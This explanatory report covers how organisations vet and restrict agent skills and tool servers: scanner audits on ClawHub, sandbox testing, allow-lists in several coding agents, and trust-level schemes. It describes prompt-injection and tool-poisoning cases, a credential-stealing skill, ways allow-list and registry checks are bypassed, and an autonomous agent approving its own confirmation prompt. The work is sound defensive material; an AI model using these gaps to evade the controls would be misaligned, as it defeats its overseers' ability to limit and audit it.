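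The check also has to run in strict mode, where it fails if the folder contains any file the publisher did not sign. An agent may read an added file just as it reads a signed one. NVIDIA recommends strict mode for production, but the sample commands in its announcement of verified skills use an option that ignores unsigned files. An installer should leave that option off unless someone has documented a reason for it.

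According to NVIDIA's *Release Checklist*, the release scan works on a filtered copy of the skill's folder, whereas the signature covers the whole folder. A skill can therefore have a valid signature that covers files the release scan never checked. The user can close this gap by running SkillSpector on the complete folder before installing, or the publisher could close it by shipping only the scanned files.

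NVIDIA's own product teams supply these skills, so "NVIDIA-verified" is a publisher's statement about its own work. A company that installs skills from outsiders must review them itself. After its reviewer approves the invoice skill, the company can sign that copy with its own key and have the host program accept only that signature. The signature records the company's approval as well as Larkfield's authorship.

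### ClawHub's scanners and verdicts

ClawHub publishes tens of thousands of skills from strangers, so it has to automate most of its review. Its first scheme, a partnership between OpenClaw and VirusTotal, computed a hash of each new skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If there was no earlier analysis, a language model examined the skill's whole folder. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned from the start that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a database of known threats.

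By the end of May 2026, ClawHub had its own review system, ClawScan. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawScan combines the results of static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector with information about the skill's origin. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, ClawScan classified 25,504 (38%) as suspicious and 206 as malicious.

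The suspicious class contains more than a third of the registry, so it is too broad to use as a block list. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a March verdict on a skill for auditing the security of AI services. The model found the skill's instructions coherent but labelled it suspicious because it mentioned an outside database without explaining how it would reach the database. That month ClawHub rated another auditing skill benign, with advice to read the whole script before running it, even though the skill reads many system files. A user who looked only at the labels would not have known that the benign skill was the more powerful of the two.

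The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and that all three agreed on 0.69% of the registry. They attribute this to differences in what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal, which gathers the results of about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills, where the concern is usually excessive access or a mismatch with the stated purpose. The pattern is plausible, but it can't establish which scanner is more accurate, because the model that classified the skills as malicious or suspicious had been given the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, acknowledge that no human checked the automated labels in this release.

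ClawHub has since changed what it shows to users. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines six statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a high-impact concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

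A separate risk level of low, medium or high describes how much the skill could do when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts might show Review with medium risk, meaning that it appears legitimate but can act through the user's account. Two ratings are better than a single label because they let an administrator set stricter conditions for a skill that is legitimate but powerful. A Pass still leaves some doubt, because the public page hides low-confidence findings. An organisation that installs skills automatically should also treat Pending and Error as refusals.

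The set of scanners has changed too. The current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own analysis. An earlier copy also listed VirusTotal, as supporting evidence that could not replace ClawScan's analysis. Anyone who relies on a ClawHub status should therefore record its date and the scanners used.

### A registry that doubled in 91 days

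*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest account of how review at ClawHub has coped with growth. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the registry's contents on 20 March 2026, collected the full listing on 22 June, and checked in July which skills were still there. The number of listed skills rose from 33,399 to 65,175 over the 91 days to June. Of the skills still listed in June, 26,229 dated from March.

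In June, 77.86% of these skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. The top tenth of skills received 46.93% of downloads. A registry that relies on users to report problems will probably get few reports about the other skills.

Most of the skills that users passed over could still do something consequential. Xiong and Zhang searched the readable skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands, using the network or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85.06%. The search matches text, so a harmless web link can count as network access, and nobody has measured its accuracy. Of 153,986 matches, only 450 came from permissions that the skill's author had declared in the manifest, and the rest came from the wording of the skill, so a reviewer who reads only the manifest will learn almost nothing about what a typical ClawHub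 skill does.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether a skill's public record predicts that the registry will keep listing it, using seven features that included downloads, stars, number of versions and number of scripts. In the March data, skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. When the June data was limited to skills created by 20 March, the skills that stayed listed again tended to have fewer downloads, and none of the seven features kept the direction it had in the full June data. Staying listed is a weak measure of quality, because 97.54% of the June skills were still there in July. But if popularity does not consistently predict even that, a registry has little reason to let popular skills skip review.

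### How accurate the scanners were

Declared permissions and user feedback provide little information, so review relies mostly on automatic scanners. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them on ClawHub: a language-model scanner, a static analyser and VirusTotal. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of those. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

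To determine which scanner was right when they disagreed, two experienced reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human attention, such as a threat to privacy or money. Powerful abilities alone were not enough. After discussing the cases they disagreed on, they flagged 69 skills and passed 111. The sample deliberately included rare combinations of scanner results, so Xiong and Zhang weighted each case to represent the pool they had drawn it from.

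| Scanner | Problem skills it flagged (sensitivity) | Sound skills it passed (specificity) | Share of its flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The language-model scanner found far more of the problems but raised more false alarms than static analysis. Reviewers found problems in 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The published rates imply that about 107 skills in the pool had problems and that all three scanners missed about 37 of them. Together, the scanners therefore caught about 65%, only four points more than the language-model scanner caught alone.

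These figures cover only a small part of the registry. To ensure that the reviewers and scanners had seen identical files, Xiong and Zhang kept only skills whose latest version in June matched a copy archived on 20 March. That left a pool of 276, less than half a percent of the 61,990. The pool excludes skills updated since 20 March and those created after that date, which make up more than half of the June registry. The sample is also small, and the language-model scanner's true sensitivity within the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. Xiong and Zhang also disclose some departures from their planned procedure. The audit is good evidence that these scanners miss many problems and disagree about the rest, but another registry would need to measure its own rates.

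### False alarms and reviewers' hours

When malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 skills, of which 16 are malicious, the 0.16% rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in January. With a sensitivity of 61%, the language-model scanner flags about 10 of the 16 and misses 6. With a specificity of 81.28%, it also flags 18.72% of the 9,984 harmless skills, or about 1,870. A reviewer who checks every flagged skill will find about one malicious skill for every 190 examined.

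The calculation is only illustrative, because a "flag" in the audit covers more than malicious skills. A scanner may be more or less sensitive to deliberate attacks than to problems in general, and some of the 1,870 would have faults worth fixing. Still, a smaller share of a scanner's flags will be right when problem skills are rare. In the audit, two-thirds of the same scanner's flags were right, largely because problem skills made up nearly 40% of the pool.

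Having people review every skill would also take a lot of labor. At 15 minutes each, the 26,229 surviving listings from March would take 6,557 hours to review. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so finishing within a month would take about 41 reviewers. This estimate leaves out updates to older skills, skills that ClawHub had already removed by June, and any second opinion. If people reviewed only the skills that the language-model scanner flags, a little over a third of them, about 15 reviewers would be enough, but nobody would look for problems the scanner had missed.

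A registry can also save effort by running a cheap check before an expensive one. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a design in which static analysis scores every skill and blocks those with high scores. Only the roughly 2% that it cannot classify confidently go to a language model, which cuts the cost of scanning by a factor of about 50. The design relies on static analysis being right about the other 98%. ClawHub's static scanner, a different program, missed more than three-quarters of the problem skills in Xiong and Zhang's audit. A registry that uses this design should also send a random sample of cleared skills to human reviewers to estimate how many problem skills it is missing.

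A scanner that looks only for malicious behavior, rather than every kind of weakness, can produce a much shorter list of findings. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that follows data from file to file. The paper's example is a troubleshooting skill that steals credentials. The skill's instructions tell the agent to gather diagnostic files, its configuration adds a credentials file to the bundle, and its script uploads the bundle. Each file looks routine by itself, so the theft is visible only when the credentials are traced through all three.

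When Wang and colleagues ran the system on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious. At 15 minutes each, one person could check the 620 in a month. The platforms had not yet confirmed the 400 when Wang and colleagues published. Nobody reviewed the skills that the system had passed, so the share of malicious skills it caught across those registries is unknown.

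Their results also show that test scores are a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on a registry. On a benchmark of 200 skills, the system wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the large collection, yet only 220 of its flags there went unconfirmed. Test scores can also make a scanner look better than it is. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. A scanner that recognises this trick will score well on real samples but may still miss most other kinds of attack. A buyer should ask for a scanner's results by type of attack and its false-alarm rate on ordinary skills.

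### Observing behaviour in a sandbox

In July 2026, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that disguised malicious test skills passed most of the scanners they tried, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. The same team built SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by its behaviour. An agent runs the skill in a sandbox while SkillDetonate records the resulting operating-system activity, including files read, programs started and network connections opened. This helps because a skill has to read a password and send it somewhere to steal it, however its instructions are worded.

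SkillDetonate marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and tracks the marker through files, programs, network traffic and the model's context, even if the skill encodes the data. If the skill produces new instructions partway through, SkillDetonate passes them back to the agent to observe the next step too.

The system caught 97% of attacks in a benchmark the team built and 87% of real malicious skills. It had a false-alarm rate of about 2% and took about two and a half minutes per skill. At those rates, it would catch about 14 of the 16 malicious skills among the 10,000 in the earlier example and raise about 200 false alarms, so about one flag in 15 would be a malicious skill. Reviewers would have far fewer flags to check than the 1,880 from the language-model scanner. But the 2% comes from the team's benchmark, and the rate could be higher in a real registry, where legitimate tools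 such as password managers can trigger the monitoring, as they did in the January study.

Most earlier work ran only some skills in a sandbox. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that two earlier studies of agent skills, including the January one, ran only those that a first screen had selected. Computing time is no longer a strong reason for a registry to limit testing this way. Running all 65,175 skills that were on ClawHub in June, at two and a half minutes each, would take about 2,700 hours of computing, or a little over a day on 100 machines. Running every submission would let the registry catch harmful skills that look harmless when read.

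A sandbox's main weakness is that it records only what the agent does during the run. If the agent skips the harmful step, there is nothing to observe, which is the leading reason SkillDetonate misses real malicious skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which combines scanning with a sandbox, therefore warns against treating one quiet run as proof that a skill is benign. The paper also keeps the agent's account separate from the system's records. If an agent reports that it refused to send a file, the network log is still the evidence of whether the file left.

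Reviewers can reduce this weakness by running a skill on several tasks and with more than one model. For the invoice skill, they might use an ordinary invoice, a damaged PDF and an invoice that contains instructions addressed to the agent, all with invented bank details that are easy to spot in network traffic. If nothing unexpected happens, they should enter "no unexpected activity in three runs" in the registration record rather than "safe", because the runs can't establish that the skill is safe. The entry should also include the tasks, the models, the date and the hash of the files.

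## Allow-lists: what an entry identifies and where it is enforced

An allow-list turns a reviewer's decision into a rule that software can apply. It lists the approved capabilities, and the host program blocks all others, including any that nobody has reviewed yet. With a deny-list, the host blocks only the listed capabilities, so in ClawHavoc it would have let the malicious skills through until someone identified them.

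Agents rarely block tool servers by default. Claude Code lets users connect any server unless an administrator restricts access, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. If there is no allow-list, Claude Code allows every server, but if the list is empty, it allows only the servers that the organisation supplies and a few built-in ones. In Codex, an empty list also disables every tool server, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. An administrator who wants to shut everything off should therefore keep an empty list, because deleting the list removes the restriction.

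How much protection an allow-list gives depends on where the check runs and what each entry identifies, which can be anything from a name to the exact bytes of a program.

### GitHub's two lists

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works in several editors, has a weaker allow-list and a stronger one. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced the weaker list in September 2025 for a test version of Microsoft's code editor. A company hosts its own registry of approved tool servers and chooses one of two policies. Under "Allow all", the registry only helps developers find approved servers. Under "Registry only", only servers in the registry may run, according to GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry*.

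GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that users can get around the "Registry only" check by editing configuration files. The check compares only a server's name or ID with the registry. It doesn't check the command or address that the configuration file lists separately for that server.

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced the stronger list in August. Administrators put the list in a managed settings file that Copilot applies on developers' machines and users cannot override. An entry can match a remote server's address, a local server's exact launch command, or a name. If the configuration is malformed or Copilot cannot verify it, Copilot blocks the server. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends this file and says the registry method has "weaker enforcement".

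The same comparison describes the managed file's matching as secure and "based on name, URL, or stdio commands" (a stdio server runs locally). GitHub's own August announcement, however, describes name matching as a convenience and not a security control, because users can rename servers. A company that copies its old list of names into the new file will therefore gain little security.

At first the Copilot app, its command-line program and VS Code enforced the managed file, and GitHub (2026) extended it to JetBrains editors twelve days later. By November, Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* stated that, from version 1.145, VS Code runs a server on the managed list even if the registry omits it, and blocks a server in the registry unless it matches the managed list. VS Code also checks commands and addresses again after filling in any variables, so an edited entry has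 to match even if it keeps its approved name.

### What an entry can match

A name is the weakest thing to match on its own because, as Anthropic points out, a user can call any server "github". Names are still useful when combined with other identifiers. For example, Codex enables a server only if both its name and its command or address match the same entry.

Combining names with other kinds of entry can leave a gap. In Claude Code, a name entry no longer admits remote servers once the list contains an address, and no longer admits local servers once it contains a command. If a list contains the name "github" and one approved command, Claude Code blocks a local server called "github" that runs some other command, but allows a remote server called "github" at any address. Adding the real server's address to the list closes the gap.

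An address identifies where requests go. Claude Code's address entries can contain wildcards, so one entry can approve every subdomain of a company's domain, including whatever anyone later puts on a new one. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a hostname written out in full covers only the standard port, so a deny-list entry for a test server may miss the same server on another port.

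For local servers, an allow-list entry usually identifies the launch command. Claude Code compares the program and every argument, in order. Codex's documentation, as of June 2026, shows entries that contain only the program. *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml (#9101)*, the code change that introduced the Codex list, compares the program and ignores its arguments. An entry for a general-purpose launcher such as npx, which downloads and runs packages from the npm registry, would therefore approve every package it can run. The administrator can avoid this by installing a separate program for each approved server and listing that program. It should be in a folder that ordinary users cannot change, because someone could otherwise replace the file at an approved path, a risk noted in the same code change.

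An exact command can also leave out part of what determines a server's behaviour. Claude Code does not compare environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, and some of these change what code the program loads. Anthropic's remedy is a file called managed-mcp.json, in which the organisation defines each server in full, including its environment variables. Users then cannot add their own servers.

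Amp, another coding agent, matches local servers by package. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, approval covers every version of a package with a given name and registry type, npm or Python. Amp refuses direct web addresses, local paths, alternative registries, launcher options known to add other packages, and environment variables that change what the launcher runs. It accepts other launcher options for compatibility. This is in effect a deny-list inside the allow-list, so a dangerous new launcher option would pass until Amp added it to the deny-list. Claude Code's exact comparison refuses every extra argument, but it also rejects harmless variations that Amp accepts.

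A hash is the strictest option, but none of the documented formats for Copilot, Claude Code, Codex or Amp has a field for one. Hash matching was considered for the Codex change but deferred because it "would break updates". An administrator can get a similar restriction by running a server in a container, a packaged copy of a program and its dependencies. The launch command can refer to the container image by its hash, and a list that compares every argument will then approve only that image.

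A signature rule would accept anything signed with an approved publisher's key, so updates would keep working, but malicious updates signed with that key would also be accepted. If the company accepts only its own signature on reviewed copies, the rule becomes nearly as strict as a hash rule.

### One server under four rules

Suppose Larkfield, the invented publisher of the invoice skill, also sells a tool server that looks up suppliers. Customers can run it locally as a package or connect to a remote copy on Larkfield's machines. After a company approves the server, Larkfield releases an update. Then an employee edits a local configuration file so that the approved name starts a different program. Next, Larkfield sells the product to another firm, which keeps the name and address. Finally, the remote copy gains a tool for changing suppliers' bank details.

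| What the entry matches | Update | Edited local configuration | New owner | Remote server adds a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Exact launch command, or exact address for the remote copy | Runs, unless the command fixes a version | Does not run | Runs | Runs |
| Package name and registry | Runs | Does not run | Runs | Rule does not apply |
| Hash of the approved files | Does not run | Does not run | Runs until the files change | Rule does not apply |

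Only the hash stops an ordinary update, whether or not stopping it is desirable. A command that pins a version keeps the old version running, provided the package registry never replaces the files behind a version number. The hash also has a limit in the second column, because it covers the server's files and would miss an edit that changes only an environment variable.

No rule blocks the server when Larkfield sells it, because the sale changes neither the files nor the address. The hash rule would block the new owner's first release. A signature rule would block that release only if the new owner signs with a new key, and the old key may well be part of the sale. The company needs to hear about the transfer from the registry or Larkfield.

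The last column is the most worrying. The two rules that could apply to a remote server both let the new tool through.

### Remote servers and tool-level entries

The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time. The customer receives only a list of tools and the results of calls, so it can hash only the tool descriptions. An approved address shows only that requests go to the right domain.

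A server-level entry approves every tool the server offers, including any its operator adds later. With tool-level entries, an added tool does not run until someone approves it.

Docker's gateway supports both kinds of entry. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes rules that permit or forbid an action. The gateway refuses any governed request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. Docker's sample policy lets developers register a server only under one name and at one address, then lets agents call only that server's read-only tools. The policy fixes the name because later rules refer to it, and they would not cover the same address registered under a second name.

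The server supplies the "read-only" label, and Docker describes it as advisory. If Larkfield's new tool has a false read-only label, the sample policy permits it. A tool with no label is safer because the gateway treats it as able to make destructive changes, according to Docker's *MCP policy reference*. To avoid depending on labels, Larkfield can permit the supplier search by name. The new bank-details tool then matches no "permit" rule, and the gateway refuses it. The rule should also name the server, since a tool name alone matches every server that has a tool with that name.

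Docker's rules can also depend on a call's inputs. One example permits an expense-approval tool only for amounts up to 500. If a request has no readable amount, the "permit" does not match and the gateway refuses the call. Writing the limit as a "forbid" on amounts over 500 would be a mistake, because the "forbid" would not match a request without a readable amount, and any broader "permit" would let the call through.

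Some host programs let users configure individual tools. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* page shows a Codex configuration that enables two tools from a server and sets when Codex asks for approval. The example is in the user's own configuration, so a careful user can restrict tools this way, but it does not force other users to do so.

A tool approved by name can still change what it does. Larkfield could start storing every supplier search query without changing the tool's name or description. The host program can compare tool descriptions with the approved ones as part of re-approval after changes, but this cannot show what happens on Larkfield's machines. A local copy of the server is safer for confidential data. If there isn't one, the agent should send the remote server as little as possible.

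Docker's gateway does not filter lists of tools, so a list can include tools that the policy will refuse when the agent calls them. Malicious instructions in a refused tool's description (tool poisoning) could still steer the model toward misusing a permitted tool. A gateway should therefore remove refused tools from the list before the model receives it.

### Lists for skills

JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking packages, applies allow-lists to skills. Its *Govern the Skills Registry* shows a policy that approves individual versions of a skill for a project, so an approval for version 2.3.1 of the invoice skill would not extend to 2.3.2. If an agent invokes an unapproved version, the user sees a message with the names of the skill, the project and the policies that blocked it.

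JFrog still labels this enforcement a preview. Administrators can write and view policies without turning the preview on, but the policies will not block anything while it is off. A company could easily believe its allow-list is being enforced when it is not.

Blocking a skill's use also does not always keep its text away from the model. JFrog warns that Cursor, an AI code editor, loads a skill's full content into the chat as soon as the skill is available, whatever its scan or policy status. JFrog advises starting a new chat. Keeping unapproved skills out of the folders the editor reads would prevent the problem.

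Other lists approve a source. Copilot in JetBrains editors can restrict plugins, which are bundles of add-ons, to approved marketplaces. Such a list takes little work to maintain, but it approves everything in the marketplace, including plugins added later. This approach makes sense for a marketplace that the company runs itself.

### Where the check runs

A check performed by one host program does not cover other host programs on the same computer. VS Code, for example, can run Claude and Codex agents alongside Copilot's. The Claude and Codex agents cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables them by default when such settings are present. Since version 1.147, an administrator can re-enable them, but Microsoft warns that they run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxing, tool servers and plugins. A company that allows three coding agents needs three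 lists, or a gateway that all three must use.

Users also must not be able to override a list in the host program. By default, Claude Code merges the administrator's allow-list with any list in the user's settings, so users can approve extra servers. The allowManagedMcpServersOnly setting makes Claude Code use only the administrator's list. A similarly named setting locks permission rules but has no effect on tool servers.

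Codex and Amp behave differently when a computer cannot reach the source of its allow-list. Codex can fetch its rules from OpenAI's service and keep a signed copy. If the fetch fails and it has no valid copy, it continues without those rules, so people can keep working during an outage. An administrator can keep the allow-list in force during the outage too by also putting it in a system file on each computer, which Codex uses for anything the cloud rules leave unset. Amp keeps the restriction in force by blocking every tool server the computer would start itself until the computer can reach the registry. Amp's own service checks remote servers, so if the registry is on a private network, those servers stay blocked until that service can reach it.

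A gateway can apply one policy to many agents and inspect individual calls. Docker's gateway checks a server when a developer registers it and again when an agent uses it, with separate rules for each check. A new registration rule does not affect servers already registered, so the administrator also needs rules for use. Agents that connect directly to a server bypass the gateway, so the company's network has to block those connections. Docker says its organisation policies apply to the sandboxes of licensed members, and that if enforcement is not active for a user, the gateway itself permits all tool-server activity.

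An organization can also combine a device setting with a central catalogue. In JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings*, administrators approve tool servers in JFrog's catalogue and copy a block of generated settings into Claude Code. The settings allow the exact command that starts JFrog's Agent Guard program from JFrog's package registry, and the catalogue determines which servers developers can use. Administrators can then approve a server in one place, but the arrangement depends on Agent Guard working correctly on every machine.

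Updates to a host program can change what an existing allow-list does. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code applied the allow-list to every server in the organisation's managed-mcp.json file. Newer versions exempt most of them. If an organisation had used the allow-list to block some of those servers, they would start running after the upgrade without notice. Version 2.1.305 widened the exemption. Deny-list entries still work on exempt servers, and Anthropic recommends adding them before the upgrade. After any upgrade, an administrator should try one approved server and one harmless server that the policy ought to block. Microsoft gives similar advice for VS Code and recommends checking what actually ran, because an agent's response is not reliable evidence.

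### Exceptions

Every allow-list needs a way to make exceptions for teams with unusual needs, and a good exception is an entry with limits. For example, if a developer needs an unapproved server for a two-week migration, the administrator can add that server's exact address for the developer's team and put an owner and an end date in the registration record.

Products differ in how narrowly they let an exception apply. GitHub lets an enterprise mark its lists as overridable, so that a team can have its own. Anthropic does not yet support group-specific settings when it delivers them from its own servers, but an organisation can install separate settings files on different groups' computers. Codex supports groups but applies only the first group rule that matches a user. If the migration team's rule comes first, it has to repeat the whole tool-server list, because Codex will not take the list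 from a later group rule.

Exceptions for people are riskier than exceptions for servers. JFrog's "Model Governor" role lets a project member use unknown skills with no scan or policy check. Amp can apply its registry to named users only, which leaves everyone else unrestricted, including new employees who haven't been added yet. Few people should have a role like JFrog's, and Amp's registry should normally apply to the whole workspace.

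An allow-list entry with an end date usually stays in force until someone remembers to remove it. An entry in Claude Code's list contains a single value to match and has no field for a date. Docker's rules for tool calls can depend on the time of the request, so an exception can expire automatically.

Docker can ask for confirmation before a tool call, but this is no substitute for an administrator's exception because the prompt goes to the session that made the request. Docker notes that this does not separate the person asking from the person approving, and that an autonomous client could answer the prompt itself.

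### The cost of a strict list

Strict lists take work to maintain. Suppose a company approves 40 local servers by hash and each releases two updates a month. At 15 minutes per review, the company spends 20 hours a month reviewing updates. Until each review is finished, staff run the old version, which may have a security flaw that the update fixes.

The more serious objection to a strict list is that it drives people to unapproved tools. A developer whose server stops working can switch to another agent or move the task to a personal laptop. The company then loses both its logs and its control, and may be worse off than with a looser list. The vendors' documentation describes these controls but doesn't measure how often people work around them, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

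Some of the pressure comes from how products block servers. When a new policy blocks a server that a user has already set up, Claude Code removes the server from the user's list without warning. The first version of the Codex list disabled servers without recording why. In either case, users will probably assume the agent is broken. JFrog's message links to a request form, so users at least know what to do next.

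Before enforcing an allow-list, administrators can also have Claude Code log which servers and tools staff use. They could use a few weeks of those logs to decide which servers to review first, so that most people lose nothing when the list takes effect. After that, how quickly the company answers requests probably matters more than how strict the list is, because a developer who can get a decision in a day has less reason to look for a way around the list.

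A company without an allow-list also has unapproved tools. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* describes three routes by which servers enter its Agent 365 platform: Microsoft's own catalogue, outside vendors and internal teams. None requires a security review by default. These servers run with the access the company has given its agents, whereas a tool on a personal laptop has only the access its user can bring to that laptop. The company can limit that access further by letting only managed computers connect to its accounts system and code repositories.

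Not every capability needs the same strictness. The invoice skill handles bank details, so approving it by hash is worth the repeated reviews. For a local server that only searches public documentation, the company could approve the package by name and accept updates without review, as long as the server cannot read anything confidential.

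## Trust levels and the permissions attached to them

An allow-list either permits a capability or blocks it. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a skill but has never seen it used, the company must either refuse it or accept everything it might do. Trust levels allow partial access. An administrator assigns each capability to a class, such as "quarantined" or "verified", and the host program applies the same permissions to everything in that class. For example, the company can let an invoice skill read invoices but require a person to approve each entry it drafts.

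A trust level has to set which text the agent may load, which tools it may call, which files and network addresses those tools can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Loading text has to be controlled because a skill's instructions influence the model before any tool runs. *Dynamic Agent Skills* adds two easily overlooked channels, the text a program prints and any model bundled with the skill.

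### Quarantine in Zeph

Zeph, an open-source host program, applies four trust levels to tool calls in *trust_gate.rs* (2026): trusted, verified, quarantined and blocked. If a skill is blocked, the agent cannot use any tool while the skill is active. If it is quarantined, the gate refuses shell commands, file changes, web requests, saving to the agent's memory and every tool from a tool server. The agent can still read files.

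With the invoice skill in quarantine, the agent could open a text copy of an invoice and summarise it in the chat. It could not run the skill's script or create a draft entry, even if the user clicked "approve", because the gate checks the skill's trust level again after a user confirms a call. This is sensible, since a user in the middle of a task is in a poor position to review a skill.

The gate treats trusted and verified skills identically, applying permission rules that can allow a call, refuse it or require the user's approval. In supervised mode, though, a tool with no rule runs without approval. Moving a skill from quarantined to verified can therefore mean that a tool-server call the gate always refused now runs without the user being asked. An administrator should write rules for those tools before raising the skill's level.

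Zeph's quarantine uses a deny-list. The gate blocks any tool named on either a list of forbidden names or a list of tool-server tools that the host program fills in at startup, and it allows every other tool. An allow-list of the few tools that a quarantined skill may use would close this gap.

The gate also holds only one level at a time, and the host program can change it during a session. A quarantined skill's instructions may still be in the model's context when the host program raises the level for the next skill, and they could then lead the model to use tools that the quarantine had blocked. To prevent this, the host program should keep the lowest level set so far until it clears the context.

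### How the published schemes differ

*SoK* proposes four tiers based on what the agent may do with a skill. In the lowest, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. In the second, it loads the instructions. In the third, it can act, but each action needs the user's approval or runs in a restricted sandbox. In the highest, it acts within limits set in advance, without needing approval for each action.

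A skill in the instruction tier can still cause actions that the tier was supposed to exclude, because the model can write tool calls as usual once it has read the skill's instructions. *SoK* therefore requires the host program to block tool use while the agent reads them. Zeph does this for most tools.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, define trust levels by how a person supervises the work. In "shadow", the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. In "assist", a person approves each draft first. In "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a fraction of the results afterwards. In "full", the agent acts freely and people can audit the record later. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess new customers on its own but only draft contract terms. Sensitive actions, such as refunds above a threshold, need a person at every level.

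This scale restricts a skill's actions but not what it can read, as Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge. At the "shadow" level, the invoice skill could still give the agent every bank account number in a shared folder. A company that adopts the scale also needs to limit which files each skill can read.

Trust levels can also be based on where a skill came from. The survey *Agent Skills for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes four gated tiers that tie a deployed skill's permissions to its origin. Origin is quick to check, but a well-known publisher can still release a carelessly written skill.

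*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates a trust score and converts it into one of four levels. *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes a registry that deliberately has only two levels. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sets the level by how thoroughly someone has verified that a skill does only what its manifest lists.

| Scheme | Levels, least trusted first | What sets the level | What the level changes |
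|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | Metadata only; instructions; supervised execution; autonomous execution | Origin and past behaviour | What the agent loads, and whether its actions need approval |
| *Agent Skills for Large Language Models* | Four tiers | Origin, with gates | What the skill may do once deployed |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Shadow; assist; autonomous-sampled; full | A person's decision | When a person checks the agent's actions |
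| Bhardwaj | Unsigned; signed; community verified; formally verified | A score from four signals | Whether company policy permits installation |
| Saha and Hemanth | Community; verified | Whether Anthropic published the skill | The label that users see |
| Metere | Unverified; declared; tested; formal | A reviewer's statement, a test or a proof | Which irreversible actions need a person |
| Zeph | Blocked; quarantined; verified; trusted | A setting in the host program | Which tools the agent may call |

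"Verified" means something different in nearly every row. In Skilldex it means that Anthropic published the skill, while in Zeph it gives the skill shell access unless a rule blocks it. A company that imports a skill from another system should discard the old label and decide on the permissions itself.

### Metere's manifest and loading checks

Metere starts from the position that a skill is untrusted code until someone verifies its behaviour, and that a signature alone does not change this. Each manifest has five required fields:

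- a label for how sensitive the skill's data is
- the list of permissions the skill needs
- the key of whoever signed it
- a version number, so that nobody can substitute an older signed copy
- the verification level

The permissions come from a short, fixed list that includes reading files under a given path, connecting to a named network host, starting a program, posting to a channel and making a payment. Most permissions specify a target, so a manifest can allow access to one folder without allowing access to the rest of the disk.

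When the host program starts, and before it reads anything from outside, it takes each skill through seven checks:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects missing or unknown fields.
2. It looks up the signer in the company's list of trusted keys.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's content.
4. It confirms that the signer may approve skills for data this sensitive.
5. It confirms that the person running the agent may handle such data.
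6. It confirms that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
7. It registers the permissions with the gate that checks tool calls, marked with that level.

If any check fails, the skill does not load and the host program logs the reason. The signer needs authority for each level, so Larkfield cannot promote its own skill by writing "tested" in the manifest.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

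The gate then sorts actions by whether they are reversible. Metere calls an action reversible if the host program can restore the earlier state by itself, using its own recent copy. Examples are a file change that the program holds in memory until it is confirmed and a database transaction that can be rolled back. Sending an email, posting publicly and deleting a file from someone else's server are irreversible.

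The route an action takes matters as much as the kind of action. A file change made through the program's buffer is reversible, but the same change made by a separate script is not. Classifying actions by route spares the host program from working out what every command does to the disk.

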